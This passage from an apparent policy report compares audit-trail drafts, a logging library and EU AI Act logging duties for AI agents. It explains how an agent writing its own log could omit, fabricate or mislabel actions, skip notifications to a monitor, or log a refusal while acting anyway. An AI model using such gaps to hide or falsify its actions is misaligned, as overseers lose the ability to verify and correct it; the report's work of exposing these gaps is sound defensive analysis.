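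The draft's section on limits is much more careful than its summary. Stone says that a malicious agent could fabricate actions and still produce a valid chain, that the times are self-reported, and that nothing in the bundle shows who owns the key. The first version, from March 2026, listed three limits. The September version lists five, including that a bundle is only as trustworthy as the software that wrote the log. The September version also recommends a separate logging process and outside timestamps for legal or financial evidence. Neither list mentions actions that the agent took without logging them.

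### What the other drafts and products claim

The links in Sharif's draft, *Agent Audit Trail*, also cover the inputs, because each is a digest of the entire previous entry. Sharif acknowledges that an agent that writes its own log could omit or alter entries without outsiders detecting it. Sharif recommends a separate recorder and claims that, with one, the agent "cannot suppress or alter its own audit trail".

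That holds only if the agent cannot bypass the recorder. One of the draft's three examples of an independent recorder is a monitoring system that receives notifications of the agent's actions. If the agent sends those notifications, it can keep an action out of the log by not sending one. Another of the examples, a gateway that observes the traffic directly, gives much better evidence.

Sharif also overstates what an entry proves about enforcement. For high-risk systems, the draft requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message. According to the draft, an entry marked "denied" and "pre-execution" proves that the system rejected the action before it ran. But the recorder fills in both labels. A faulty system could log a refusal to send an email and send it anyway, or write the entry afterwards and still label it "pre-execution". An auditor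 would need the email gateway's log to confirm that no email was sent.

AIMS claims less. It requires audit records to be tamper-evident, which supports the claim that an entry is unchanged but none of the other claims. An organisation could meet this requirement with a log that omits half the agent's actions. Zhao notes that AIMS leaves the policy and the test for compliance to each organisation, and says that approvals during a task may need more design work. AIMS has better institutional backing than the other two drafts. An IETF working group adopted its predecessor, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. AIMS is still unfinished, and its requirements bind only people who choose to implement it.

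The product page for *arcaeon-ledger*, an open-source logging library from Arcaeon, gives the most accurate description of a plain hash chain. Arcaeon asks users to read a list of "non-proofs" before the library's features. According to the list, a chain alone does not reveal whether the latest entries were removed, show who wrote an entry, or make the content true, so a chained record can still contain something the model made up. Yet Arcaeon opens the page by promising that users can *prove* what their agent did, which they cannot do if the chain does not show who wrote each entry. This list, too, does not mention that a chain cannot reveal actions that were never logged.

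### Grading integrity

An auditor can compare such products on the scale from Nian and colleagues introduced earlier, which measures how well a log resists later changes.

| Level | Protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Anyone with access can change entries undetected | Anything |
| 1, append-only | The storage prevents deletion and reordering | Whoever administers the storage may be able to lift the restriction |
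| 2, hash-chained | Changing an entry invalidates the later links | Someone can recompute the links or cut off the end |
| 3, signed | Outsiders can check the log without relying on the original system | The holder of the key can sign a false or a second version |

The scale ranks methods regardless of who controls them. An append-only store held by an outside company is on level 1, yet it could protect a tenant better than a level 2 chain that the association can recompute. No level requires an outside witness or specifies who should hold the key, so an auditor should record the level along with who holds the key and whether there is an outside witness.

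A high level doesn't show that a log is complete or true, and Nian and colleagues don't suggest that it does. The chain that Dai and colleagues added to aider would reach level 2, even though the log it protected was false. The agent's log in Zhao's state E would reach level 3 even with an email unexplained.

### Article 12 and the logging standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers what a high-risk system must be able to record. It does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them, so an operator could meet the requirement and still be unable to show that a person approved every email.

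Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. Logs are even less able to show this, because a record of someone confirming the system's actions, however many times, does not show that they understood its limitations or were aware of the bias.

These duties will start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which amended the Act. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it, so many agents will fall outside Article 12, perhaps including one that only answers repair complaints.

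Operators should check these dates against the law itself, not a log format's description of it. The August 2026 version of Sharif's draft, which came six weeks after the amendment, still says that mandatory logging takes effect that month. The official titles that Zhao cites show that ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 are both about logging, but the draft describes the first as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems and the second as one on transparency.

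Neither standard was final in late September 2026, so operators will have to wait for the published text before claiming conformity with either.

Zhao proposes that future guidance require every operator to name a second writer, such as a gateway or an authorisation server, for each type of consequential action, and to compare the two records routinely. The second record would hold only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read it and how long the operator keeps it. For the housing association's emails, it would hold the recipient, the time and a digest of the text, in a log that the team running the repairs assistant could not edit.
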